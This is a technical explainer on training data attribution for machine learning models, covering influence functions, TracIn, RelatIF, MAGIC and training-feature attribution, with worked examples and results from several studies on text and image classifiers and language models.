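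Fitting a mean is a simple way to check the estimate's accuracy. Suppose the training data are 0, 0 and 3, the model has one parameter $\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(z - \theta)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 1. There, the gradient for the 3 is $\theta - z = -2$ and the Hessian is 1, so adding weight $\epsilon$ to the 3 moves the minimum at a rate of 2 per unit of $\epsilon$. Deleting the 3 corresponds to $\epsilon = -\tfrac13$, so the influence function predicts that $\theta$ will change by $-\tfrac23$. The true change is $-1$, because the mean of the remaining data is 0.

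The estimate is too small in magnitude because it treats a deletion as a tiny change in weight. The exact shift is $2\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, and the influence function uses only its slope at $\epsilon = 0$. It therefore divides by the curvature of all three examples, although only two thirds of that curvature remains after the deletion. Dividing $-\tfrac23$ by $\tfrac23$ gives the correct $-1$.

For a mean of $n$ numbers, the influence-function estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true change from removing one of them, so the error is negligible with 6,920 examples. The error can still matter in a large model if one example supplies most of the curvature in some direction, which might happen when only one training review contains a particular word.

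Predicting the change in a test loss adds another approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line. For a test value of 2, deleting the 3 raises the loss from 0.5 to 2, an increase of 1.5. The influence estimate is only $\tfrac23$, partly because of this approximation.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the parameters. An example has a large effect if it pushes the parameters in a direction that few others constrain. Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a logistic regression that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test 7. Including it showed that many 7s were harmful because they looked very different from the test image.

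They also used influence functions to trace a set of errors to their cause. They removed 20 of the 24 children from data on 20,000 diabetic patients. Three of the four remaining children had returned to hospital. A logistic regression trained on this data then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The cause was not apparent from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a misclassified test child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

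### Assumptions that deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that second derivatives exist. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the estimates for such a model closely matched the results of retraining. A deep network usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have directions of zero curvature, which leave it with no inverse, or of negative curvature, which make the formula move the parameters towards a maximum instead of a minimum.

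Corners in the loss also cause errors in influence estimates. For a linear classifier whose loss has a corner like that of a ReLU, influence functions greatly overestimated the effect of deleting training examples. After Koh and Liang smoothed the corner for the influence calculation, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

The usual remedy for zero or slightly negative curvature is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H + \lambda I$ for some small positive $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier $1/H$ falls only from 1 to 0.99 in a direction with curvature 1, but from 1,000 to 91 in a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.001. Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, so it also changes what the score estimates.

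The Hessian of a network with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes about $p^3$ operations. Storing this matrix for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021). But the influence formula needs only the vector $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the test gradient. After computing this vector once, one can take its dot product with the gradient of every training example.

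Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector with about as much computation as a gradient takes, without storing the matrix. One way to find $H^{-1}v$ is to start with $t = v$ and repeatedly replace $t$ with $v + (I - H)t$, estimating $H$ from a few random training examples each time. With a single parameter, $H = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching $1/H = 2$. If $H = 0.01$, the values approach 100, but the 100th is only about 63. If $H$ is negative, the values grow without limit.

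This helps explain why work on BERT has often used only the last layer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that the calculation became less stable as they included more layers. One test sentence took about five minutes with the top five layers, so all 1,821 test sentences in SST2 would have taken about six days. With only the last linear layer, each took less than a hundredth of a second.

Influence scores for the last layer have a simple structure. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, let $y$ be a vector with a 1 at the correct label and zeros elsewhere, and let $h$ be the text's representation. The gradient for the last layer's weights is $(p - y)h^\top$, so the dot product of the gradients $g$ of two examples is

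$$g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_z = \big[(p_{\text{test}} - y_{\text{test}}) \cdot (p_z - y_z)\big]\,(h_{\text{test}} \cdot h_z).$$

The dot product is the similarity of the two representations, multiplied by a term for the model's errors on the two examples. Suppose two training reviews are equally similar to the test review, and a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 for one and 0.99 for the other. The dot product is 50 times as large for the first review, which the model fits badly.

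A score computed from only the last layer estimates the effect of retraining the linear layer without the example while keeping the encoder fixed. This covers all of the retraining for a classifier like those of Grunenwald and colleagues, where only the linear layer was trained. When training adjusts all of BERT, the score omits the example's effect on the encoder. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found a high correlation between scores for the top five layers and scores for the last layer, but they did not compute scores for all the layers.

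### Cheaper scores, and the problem of outliers

Several methods avoid the Hessian or reduce the dominance of examples with large gradients. Let $g$ be the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the parameters, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate at step $t$.

| Method | Score for training example $z$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | $g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_z$ |
| TracIn | $\sum_t \eta_t\, g_{\text{test}}(\theta_t) \cdot g_z(\theta_t)$ over saved checkpoints $\theta_t$ |
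| Gradient cosine | $\cos(g_{\text{test}}, g_z)$ |
| Relative influence (RelatIF) | $\cos(H^{-1/2}g_{\text{test}},\, H^{-1/2}g_z)$ |
| Representation distance | $-\lVert h_{\text{test}} - h_z\rVert^2$ |

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which records how much the test loss fell whenever training used a given example, rather than estimating what would happen without that example. One step of gradient descent on $z$ changes the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t - \eta_t g_z$. If the step is small, the test loss falls by about $\eta_t\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_z$, so a positive dot product means that the step reduced the loss on the test example.

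Adding up the changes over every training step gives the total change in test loss. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares TracIn with integrated gradients because TracIn divides a total change among training examples, much as integrated gradients divides a total change among input features. TracIn's path is the actual course of training, so it doesn't require choosing a baseline or a line through meaningless inputs.

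The division is exact only if training uses one example at a time and the scores record actual changes in loss. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call single-example training unrealistic because it would be far too slow.

In practice, TracIn uses gradients at a few saved checkpoints, which can make it less accurate, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The gradient formula can be inaccurate even for a single step. If the mean-fitting model starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes a step on the 3 with a learning rate of $\tfrac13$, it moves to 1. The loss at a test value of 2 falls by 1.5, but the formula gives a drop of 2.

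TracIn also does not measure what would happen if an example were missing from the training set. A classifier may have learned to use ratings from one review containing "8/10", but it might have learned the same thing from the next such review if the first had been missing.

Outliers are a problem for both TracIn and ordinary influence functions. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn can overestimate the influence of examples with unusually large gradients. Suppose the test gradient is $(1, 1)$, a relevant training example has the gradient $(1, 1)$, and an outlier has $(10, -5)$. Ranking by dot product with the test gradient puts the outlier first (5 against 2), but ranking by cosine similarity puts the relevant example first (1 against 0.32).

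In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) apply the same correction to influence functions, dividing an example's influence on the test loss by a measure of its influence on its own loss. They found that ordinary influence functions tended to select atypical or misclassified examples with little connection to the test example, while RelatIF selected more specific ones. They add that someone looking for bad data might want to see the examples each method selects.

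Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, explain that when a model has a single output, the size of an example's RelatIF score does not depend on its label. The model's large error on a mislabelled example therefore does not make that example's score larger.

The last-layer formula gives a similar result for the gradient cosine. In a two-class model without a constant term in the last layer, the sizes of the errors cancel, so the gradient cosine equals the cosine between the representations, multiplied by −1 if the two examples have different labels. The two cosines therefore rank training examples with the test example's label in the same order.

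None of these scores handles groups of examples well. Adding up individual influences ignores interactions between examples, and Tailor and colleagues note that it can count near-duplicates several times. It can also underestimate a group's effect. For a mean fitted to 0, 0, 3 and 3, influence functions predict a change of $-0.375$ from deleting one 3, and so $-0.75$ from deleting both, but the actual change is $-1.5$. This matters for artefacts such as ratings, because many reviews contain one and deleting any single review may have almost no effect.

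### Removing the top examples from text datasets

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared these methods on BERT classifiers trained on SST2 and on 10,000 examples from MNLI. For 50 test texts in each dataset, they removed the 50 or 500 highest-scoring training examples, trained again, and measured how far the probability of the original prediction fell. They used the last-layer versions of all gradient-based scores. In a separate test, they used each SST2 training text as the test input, to see whether the method would rank the identical training text first:

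| Method | SST2, 50 removed | SST2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed | Ranks the identical text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 | – |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 | 0.01% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 | 0.01% |
| RelatIF | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 | 95.8% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 | 95.9% |
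| Representation distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 | 100% |
| Representation cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 | 100% |

With 500 examples removed, every method was far better than random selection, and representation distance did best on SST2. This is surprising because representation distance ignores the training labels and does not estimate influence. One likely reason is that training brings texts with the same label closer together, so the nearest neighbours mostly support the prediction.

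On MNLI, removing 500 training examples had the largest effects when they were selected by gradient dot products or influence functions. When only 50 were removed, influence functions did no better than random selection, whose results varied by about 0.02 from run to run. This suggests that the top-ranked examples, the only ones a person would have time to read, may be less informative than the list as a whole.

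In the self-retrieval test, influence functions and gradient dot products almost never ranked the identical text first, because the same few outliers with large gradients headed the list for every input. The scores may still have been correct, since a text that the model already fits well has a small gradient, and an outlier could have had more effect. But the list can't explain why the model made a particular prediction if it is the same for all of them.

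Normalisation also helped to find an abstract artefact, the word overlap between paired sentences. When a two-class model had wrongly predicted entailment because of this overlap, the highest-ranked training examples had an average overlap of 0.55 to 0.57 under RelatIF, gradient cosine, and representation distance or cosine. The average was about 0.43 under the unnormalised gradient methods, barely above the 0.40 for random examples. The last-layer formula predicts the near-identical results for gradient cosine and representation cosine.

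Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that, for the last layer of BERT, leaving out the Hessian hardly changed the order of the training examples. Influence functions gave similar rankings to gradient dot products, and RelatIF gave similar rankings to gradient cosine.

### Do influence functions predict the effect of retraining?

Removing the top 500 examples tests whether a list contains useful examples, but not whether each score is accurate. Koh and Liang tested the scores on a small image network with 2,616 parameters. For the 100 most influential training images, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, even though training had not converged.

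Influence estimates agreed less well with retraining in larger networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, began with tiny networks whose exact Hessian they could compute. The rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also lower in deeper networks, whose loss surfaces curved more sharply. These failures occurred even with the exact Hessian, so numerical approximation was not the main cause.

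On handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.95 in a small network to 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet-50. But on small colour photographs, several deep networks had correlations above 0.6, and some did better without weight decay. Each figure comes from one test image and its 40 most influential training images, so the differences between networks are uncertain. In another experiment, the estimates were good for the 100 most influential training images but much worse for images with lower scores.

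Retraining itself becomes an unreliable standard for large datasets. For two test images from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15. When they trained the original network for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also examines how researchers validate the estimates.

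In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divide the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

| Source of the mismatch | What causes it |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Influence functions describe a change near the trained parameters, while retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum. |
| Proximity | Damping discourages the parameters from moving. |
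| Non-convergence | Further training improves the model in ways that have nothing to do with the deleted example. |
| Linearisation | The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line. |
| Solver | The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian. |

The mean-fitting example has only linearisation error. In the neural networks tested, the warm start, proximity and non-convergence contributed much more error than linearisation did. In a small language model, non-convergence was the largest source of error.

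They then defined a quantity that influence functions estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at the end of training, converged or not. To measure the effect of deleting $z$, one finds the parameters that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\theta^s}(x_i)\big) - \frac1n L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2.$$

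Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for training input $x_i$, and $D_i$ measures how far it is from the original output. The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to the original ones, the second makes the model forget $z$ by raising the loss on it, and the last keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$.

For five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training images one at a time. The correlations between the influence estimates and the measured changes in test loss were:

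| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training without the image | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining figures are even lower than those of Basu and colleagues, perhaps partly because randomly chosen images have smaller effects than the most influential ones. The rank correlations with the new quantity were also lower in some networks, such as LeNet (0.52).

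Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and so are not fragile. The high correlations support this, though some agreement is inevitable because the new quantity includes the same damping and starting point as the influence formula. The correlations show that the approximation works, but not that the new quantity is the right one to estimate. It may be useful for finding out which examples the current model depends on, but someone deciding whether to delete a set of reviews and train a new classifier needs to know the effect of retraining.

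### Differentiating through the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) also study the effect of retraining, but make the comparison fairer by fixing all the random choices in training, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. No attribution to the data can predict the variation between training runs that these choices cause. With the choices fixed, Ilyas and Engstrom ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

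They give each training example $i$ a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is present and 0 if it is not. Let $f(w)$ be the final model's loss on a test example. Near the full dataset, where every weight is 1,

$$f(w) \approx f(1, \dots, 1) + \sum_i (w_i - 1)\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

MAGIC computes these derivatives by working backwards through every step of training, much as backpropagation does through the layers of a network. It does not assume that training found a minimum or require an inverse Hessian. But it still uses a straight-line approximation, so if training converged in the mean-fitting example, MAGIC would also predict a change of $-\tfrac23$ instead of $-1$.

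The researchers tested MAGIC by removing many random subsets of the training data, retraining with the same random choices, and comparing the rankings of the predicted and actual losses. They also tested two older methods. TRAK compares randomly compressed gradients, and EK-FAC approximates the curvature of the loss. With 1% of the data removed, the average rank correlation for an image classifier was 0.96 with MAGIC and at most about 0.25 with the older methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance.

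The results of retraining can therefore be highly predictable, even for a language model with billions of parameters. Much of the earlier mismatch must have come from the approximations and from randomness in training. Predictions became less accurate as more of the data was removed, up to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation. The tests removed examples at random, so they do not show how well MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group chosen for a shared artefact.

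MAGIC's main drawback is that each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one prediction by the image classifier, this was about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which was much faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. But those methods can reuse most of their work for other predictions, while MAGIC's computation must be repeated for each one. Explaining 1,000 suspicious predictions with MAGIC would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

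MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard training procedures do not. One workaround is to begin the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but the scores then miss the influence of examples used before that point.

### Gradient scores and the form of an answer

In language models, two examples with unrelated content can have a large gradient score because their answers have the same form. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) separated form from content by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, which produced 35 datasets. The same school science question could require a letter from A to D, a "true" or "false", or an answer in JSON, a structured data format. They then compared gradients for 64 examples from each dataset.

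Gradients within a dataset vary, which lowers the average cosine between datasets. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the average cosine $\hat c(A, B)$ between two datasets by the geometric mean of the average cosines within each:

$$\tilde c(A, B) = \frac{\hat c(A, B)}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}}.$$

The corrected cosine was about 0.4 between datasets with different tasks but the same kind of answer format, and close to zero between datasets with the same questions but different kinds of answer. The pattern held for eight models from four families and at checkpoints throughout training.

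The researchers then examined LESS, which uses gradient cosines to select training data for a target task. For a multiple-choice target, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selected data as in the whole collection. For a target with worked-out reasoning, examples with such reasoning were 2.4 times as common. Cosines already normalise the gradients, so normalisation does not remove the effect.

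Kim and colleagues conclude that a high gradient score does not imply a related task. This is a reason to interpret the scores carefully, but they may still be correct. Practice at answering with a letter may help a model on other multiple-choice questions, and Kim and colleagues accept that examples in the target's format often improve benchmark results. However, if these examples fill the top of the list, they could hide another artefact. The study covers only English question answering.

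### Reweighting influential examples in language models

If influence scores are accurate, deleting examples with high scores should weaken a behaviour and giving them more weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on how four language models with one to seven billion parameters decline to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to strengthen the behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained the models with these examples either deleted or doubled in weight, keeping the order of the data fixed.

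The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not help. This fits the poor results for EK-FAC on Gemma-2B in the tests of MAGIC, though the two studies measured different things. The influence scores here predicted changes in the probability of a set of reference answers, while the researchers counted how often the model declined to answer. This difference could explain some of the mismatch.

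Rewriting the same examples worked much better. The researchers kept each question but replaced its answer with either a refusal or an attempt to answer. The models declined more often after the first change and less often after the second, and both effects were larger than when random examples were rewritten in the same way. One of the selected questions asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which is clearly relevant to the behaviour.

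Luo and colleagues therefore argue that influence functions can find good places to intervene even when they do not predict the effect of reweighting, and the comparison with random examples supports this. But influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of reweighting, so success at rewriting does not make the scores accurate. For an artefact search, this suggests treating a high score as a reason to read an example, not as a measure of how much the model would change without it.

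### How much the methods agree

The choice of method also matters more for language models than the results on BERT suggested. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning seven language models on each of five datasets. Some methods used gradients, with or without the Hessian, and others used the model's internal states, a separate text-embedding model, or word overlap. Each method ranked 1,000 training documents for each model.

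Methods that used the same kind of information had similar underlying representations of the documents, but their rankings were often only moderately similar. Methods of different kinds agreed little, and rankings from gradients were almost uncorrelated with those from text embeddings. These patterns were similar across the seven models, so they do not seem to be specific to one model.

The rank correlations were much lower than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues had found on BERT. The average rank correlation between gradient similarity and influence functions with the Hessian was almost zero, although two documents' scores under one method could often be used to predict their order under the other. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement about pairs of documents despite disagreement about the full ranking.

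That interpretation is doubtful, because a ranking is only the order of its pairs. The predictor used only the difference between two scores and learned separately for each test text whether to keep or reverse the order. An accuracy of 75% therefore means that the two rankings agree on about 75% or about 25% of pairs. Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, would be about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero, the methods probably agree for some test texts and give roughly opposite rankings for others.

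Such reversals would be serious for anyone using the scores, because the most supportive training examples would be ranked as the most harmful. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so their comparison cannot show which ranking is right. Two methods can also both be useful despite low agreement. If hundreds of training reviews support the same prediction, each method can select different reviews and be right about their effect.

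## Training-feature attribution: scoring the tokens inside influential training examples

An influence score covers a training example as a whole, and a heat-map of the test input highlights only the words in that input. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore designed training-feature attribution (TFA), which scores each token in a training example by how much it contributes to that example's influence on one test prediction.

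One example of training-feature attribution (TFA) involves a classifier that wrongly flags the tweet "yo! that's sick" as toxic. One influential training example is "shut up!", and TFA highlights its exclamation mark, which suggests that the model treats the mark as a sign of toxicity. Ordinary feature attribution could also have found this artefact, since the tweet contains an exclamation mark too. TFA has a clearer advantage when the test input lacks the pattern, or when the influential examples are too long to read.

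Han and colleagues had already looked for an artefact in influential training examples, but they knew in advance to look for word overlap. TFA is meant to help people who don't yet know what is wrong with their data.

### Differentiating the influence score

Let $z = (x, y)$ be a training example and $e_j$ the embedding of its $j$th token. The simplest form of TFA takes the influence of $z$ on a test loss and differentiates it with respect to $e_j$:

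$$\nabla_{e_j}\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_{e_j}\nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

We hold fixed the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, the Hessian $H$, the test example, the label $y$ and the other tokens of $x$, so only the training example's gradient changes when the token changes.

Holding $\hat\theta$ and $H$ fixed is justified even though both depend on the training data. Koh and Liang derived the same formula by working out how the test loss would change if someone altered one training input slightly and trained again. They shifted a little weight from the original example to the altered copy, and found the new minimum as they had for a deletion. For a very small change in the input, the formula gives $n$ times the resulting rate of change in the test loss, where $n$ is the number of training examples. So, under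 the usual assumptions of influence functions, the score describes the effect of editing a token in the training data.

Koh and Liang mainly used the formula to design small changes to training images that would cause errors on test images. They also remarked that it could identify the features of a training example most responsible for a prediction, which is the idea behind TFA.

Words cannot change by tiny amounts, but Koh and Liang's approach also covers replacing one word with another. To estimate the effect of changing "8" to "3" in a training review, one computes the influence of the edited review and subtracts that of the original. This takes one extra gradient per edit and does not require evaluating the model at points between embeddings.

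### A regression small enough to check

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Aziz Bacha and Thomas George work through an example in which the right answer seems obvious. The model is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ on its weights, and the rule to learn is $y = x_1 + x_2$. All the training examples have $x_2 = 0$ except one, the point $(0, c)$ with label $c$, so the model can learn about $x_2$ only from this point.

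Take $c = 2$, $\lambda = 1$ and the test input $(0, t)$ with $t = 1$. The model's prediction is

$$\frac{tc^2}{c^2 + \lambda} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8.$$

With the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$, and $A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$, the prediction splits exactly into one term for each feature $k$ of each training example $i$:

$$f(x_*) = \sum_i \sum_k y_i\, x_{ik}\, (A x_*)_k.$$

Here $(Ax_*)_1 = 0$ and $(Ax_*)_2 = \tfrac15$, so the informative point contributes $2 \times 2 \times \tfrac15 = 0.8$ through $x_2$. Every other term is zero, so the whole prediction is credited to this one feature of one training example.

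This split is not the score that Bacha and George use for neural networks, however. For networks they differentiate, and on the same regression a gradient gives quite different answers. The scores for the informative point are as follows, if the squared values of $x_1$ in the other examples add up to 4:

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact split of the prediction | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gradient of the influence on the prediction | −0.32 | −0.24 |
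| Gradient times the feature's value | 0 | −0.48 |
| Integrated gradients of the influence, zero baseline | 0 | 0.16 |

The gradient is negative for $x_2$ and larger in magnitude for the supposedly irrelevant $x_1$. Both values are correct as slopes. Lowering $x_2$ from 2 to 1 and refitting the model with the label still at 2 raises the prediction from 0.8 to 1, because the model needs a larger weight to reach the same label from a smaller input. But lowering $x_2$ to 0 reduces the prediction to 0, and only the exact split matches this effect of removing the feature.

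Integrated gradients identifies the right feature with the right sign, but its score is a fifth of the true effect. As in the mean-fitting example, this is because the influence function still includes the informative point's curvature after the feature is removed. Here that curvature is four fifths of the total.

A text classifier can reverse the sign in a similar way. Suppose a review's representation is a single number $h$, the probability of "positive" is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-h})$, and the training label is positive. Without the Hessian, the review's influence on a positive test review is proportional to $(1 - p)h$. If adding "8/10" raises $h$ from 1 to 3, this quantity falls from 0.27 to 0.14, because the model fits the review better and its error, $1 - p$, shrinks by a larger factor than $h$ grows. A TFA heat-map could therefore mark the rating as reducing the review's influence even in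 a model that relies on ratings.

### From token scores to a suspected artefact

TFA is a family of methods because any feature attribution method can be applied to any differentiable influence score. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combined RelatIF and representation distance with plain gradients and integrated gradients. With integrated gradients, the token scores add up to the influence of the training text minus the influence of a baseline text with the same label. For a positive review, the baseline is an empty review labelled "positive", which is an odd training example.

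The gradient of the representation-distance score, $-\lVert h_{\text{test}} - h_z\rVert^2$, is zero when the two representations are identical, so every token would then have a score of zero.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues present the results in three ways:

- **Heat-maps** colour the tokens in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked training examples. A person then looks for a pattern, so this suits abstract artefacts such as word overlap.
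- **Token counts** take the top and bottom $k$% of training examples for a test input, extract the highest-scoring token from each, and sort these tokens by frequency. With 5,000 training reviews and $k = 10$, there are 1,000 tokens to count.
- **A discriminator** is a logistic regression that learns to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by the words they contain. Words with large weights are the suspects.

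Heat-maps of training examples can reveal word overlap where heat-maps of test inputs cannot. McCoy and colleagues' test pairs contain only shared words, so even a perfect heat-map would have no unshared words to contrast them with. A training pair such as "The red oak tree" and "Red oak yeah" also contains unshared words, so the overlap stands out if the heat-map marks "red" and "oak" in both sentences but not "yeah".

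The token counts need to be compared with how common each word is, because a word that appears in most reviews has more chances to rank first. The discriminator finds words that correlate with influence, whatever the reason, but does not attribute anything within an example. The sign of an influence score often depends on whether the training label matches the test label, so the top and bottom of the list may be mostly positive and mostly negative reviews. In that case, the logistic regression partly learns which words go with which label, something one could find from the data without any model.

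The full procedure has four steps:

1. Build a validation set, either by setting aside ordinary data or by collecting a small number of difficult examples.
2. Apply feature attribution, instance attribution and TFA to the model's predictions on this set.
3. For granular artefacts, combine the token rankings over the whole set and look for tokens that appear disproportionately often. For abstract artefacts, read the heat-maps.
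4. Edit the validation examples to change the suspected artefact, and check whether the predictions change.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues regard the validation set as the biggest difficulty. Attribution explains individual predictions, so an artefact that affects none of the predictions in the set will probably stay hidden. They suggest that annotators could build difficult examples interactively, but they did not test this.

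### Tests on images

Bacha and George brought TFA to image classifiers. They scored training images by gradient cosine, partly because it needs no Hessian and partly because influence functions mostly returned outliers. They also showed that RelatIF, a variant of influence functions, ranks training examples in the same order as gradient cosine when damping is very heavy. To get a map of the training image, they differentiated the cosine with respect to each pixel, then averaged the maps from about 50 noisy copies of the image to make the result less grainy.

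The maps depend on the test image. When a training photograph contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person for a test image labelled "person" and the dog for one labelled "dog". In another example, the network misclassified a sheep as a dog. The training images that contributed most to the error included a dalmatian, which looked rather like the sheep, and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog.

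For a quantitative test, they trained a small network on 90% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They picked 50 test images and, for each, the 20 most helpful images from the remaining 10%. In each helpful image they kept only the highest-scoring pixels and replaced the others with the dataset's mean. They then took one training step on this masked image and measured the change in the test image's loss. Keeping the same number of random pixels served as the control. A negative difference means that the highest-scoring pixels helped more:

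| Pixels kept | Change in loss, top pixels | Change in loss, random pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |

The highest-scoring pixels clearly did better than random ones until about 70% of the image remained. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 1,000 pairs of images as independent although the pairs involve only 50 test images. Random pixels are also a weak control. In Song and colleagues' retraining tests, accuracy fell much further when they removed one rectangle of pixels than when they removed the same share of scattered pixels. Smoothed maps tend to select connected patches, so part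 of the difference may come from the arrangement of the kept pixels. Random patches, or the pixels that an ordinary heat-map of the training image highlights, would have been fairer comparisons. The network had also never trained on the masked images, so the test measures what it could learn from them next, not what it had already learned.

Bacha and George planted a shortcut by putting a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, but not of cows, and fine-tuned a network to tell the two apart. The network often mistook sheep for cows in test images without the square. When applied to one of these mistakes, GradCAM mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not highlight the red square because the test image didn't contain one. Gradient cosine returned training images of sheep with the square, and TFA highlighted the square in them.

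TFA is meant to fill this gap, but the comparison favours it. The researchers ran GradCAM only on the test image. If they had run it on any training image of a sheep, it might well have highlighted the square too, and a person looking through those images would have noticed the square without any attribution. TFA should be more useful when only some of the training examples contain the artefact and it is harder to see.

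A further experiment varied how common the artefact was. The classes were dogs, ships and cars, and between 0% and 100% of the dog images contained a coloured patch. The researchers added the patch to test images of ships, found the ten training images that did most to cause each error, and measured how much of the top 10% of the TFA map lay inside the patch. As the patch became more common among the dogs, this share rose and accuracy on the patched ships fell. The scores therefore tracked the model's reliance on the shortcut at least roughly, though the researchers used only five test images at each level. Because these test images contained the patch, an ordinary heat-map could also have revealed it.

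### Token scores in language models

A classifier's training example has one label, but a language model learns to predict every token of a document from the tokens before it. Each token is therefore both an input and a target, which gives another way to divide a document's influence among its tokens. Roger Grosse and co-authors used this approach in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which used the EK-FAC approximation of the curvature to extend influence functions to large language models.

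The gradient of a document's loss is a sum of contributions from its positions. Let $g_{\ell,t}(d)$ be the part of the gradient for layer $\ell$ that arises at position $t$ of document $d$. For a query $q$, the score of that position is

$$\tau_t(d, q) = \sum_\ell \nabla_{\theta_\ell} L(q)^\top H_\ell^{-1}\, g_{\ell,t}(d).$$

A positive score means that training on this position should lower the loss on the query, and the scores add up to the document's total. Computing them requires no gradient with respect to the input. The score does not predict the effect of deleting the token, because the network's activations at each position contain information about earlier tokens.

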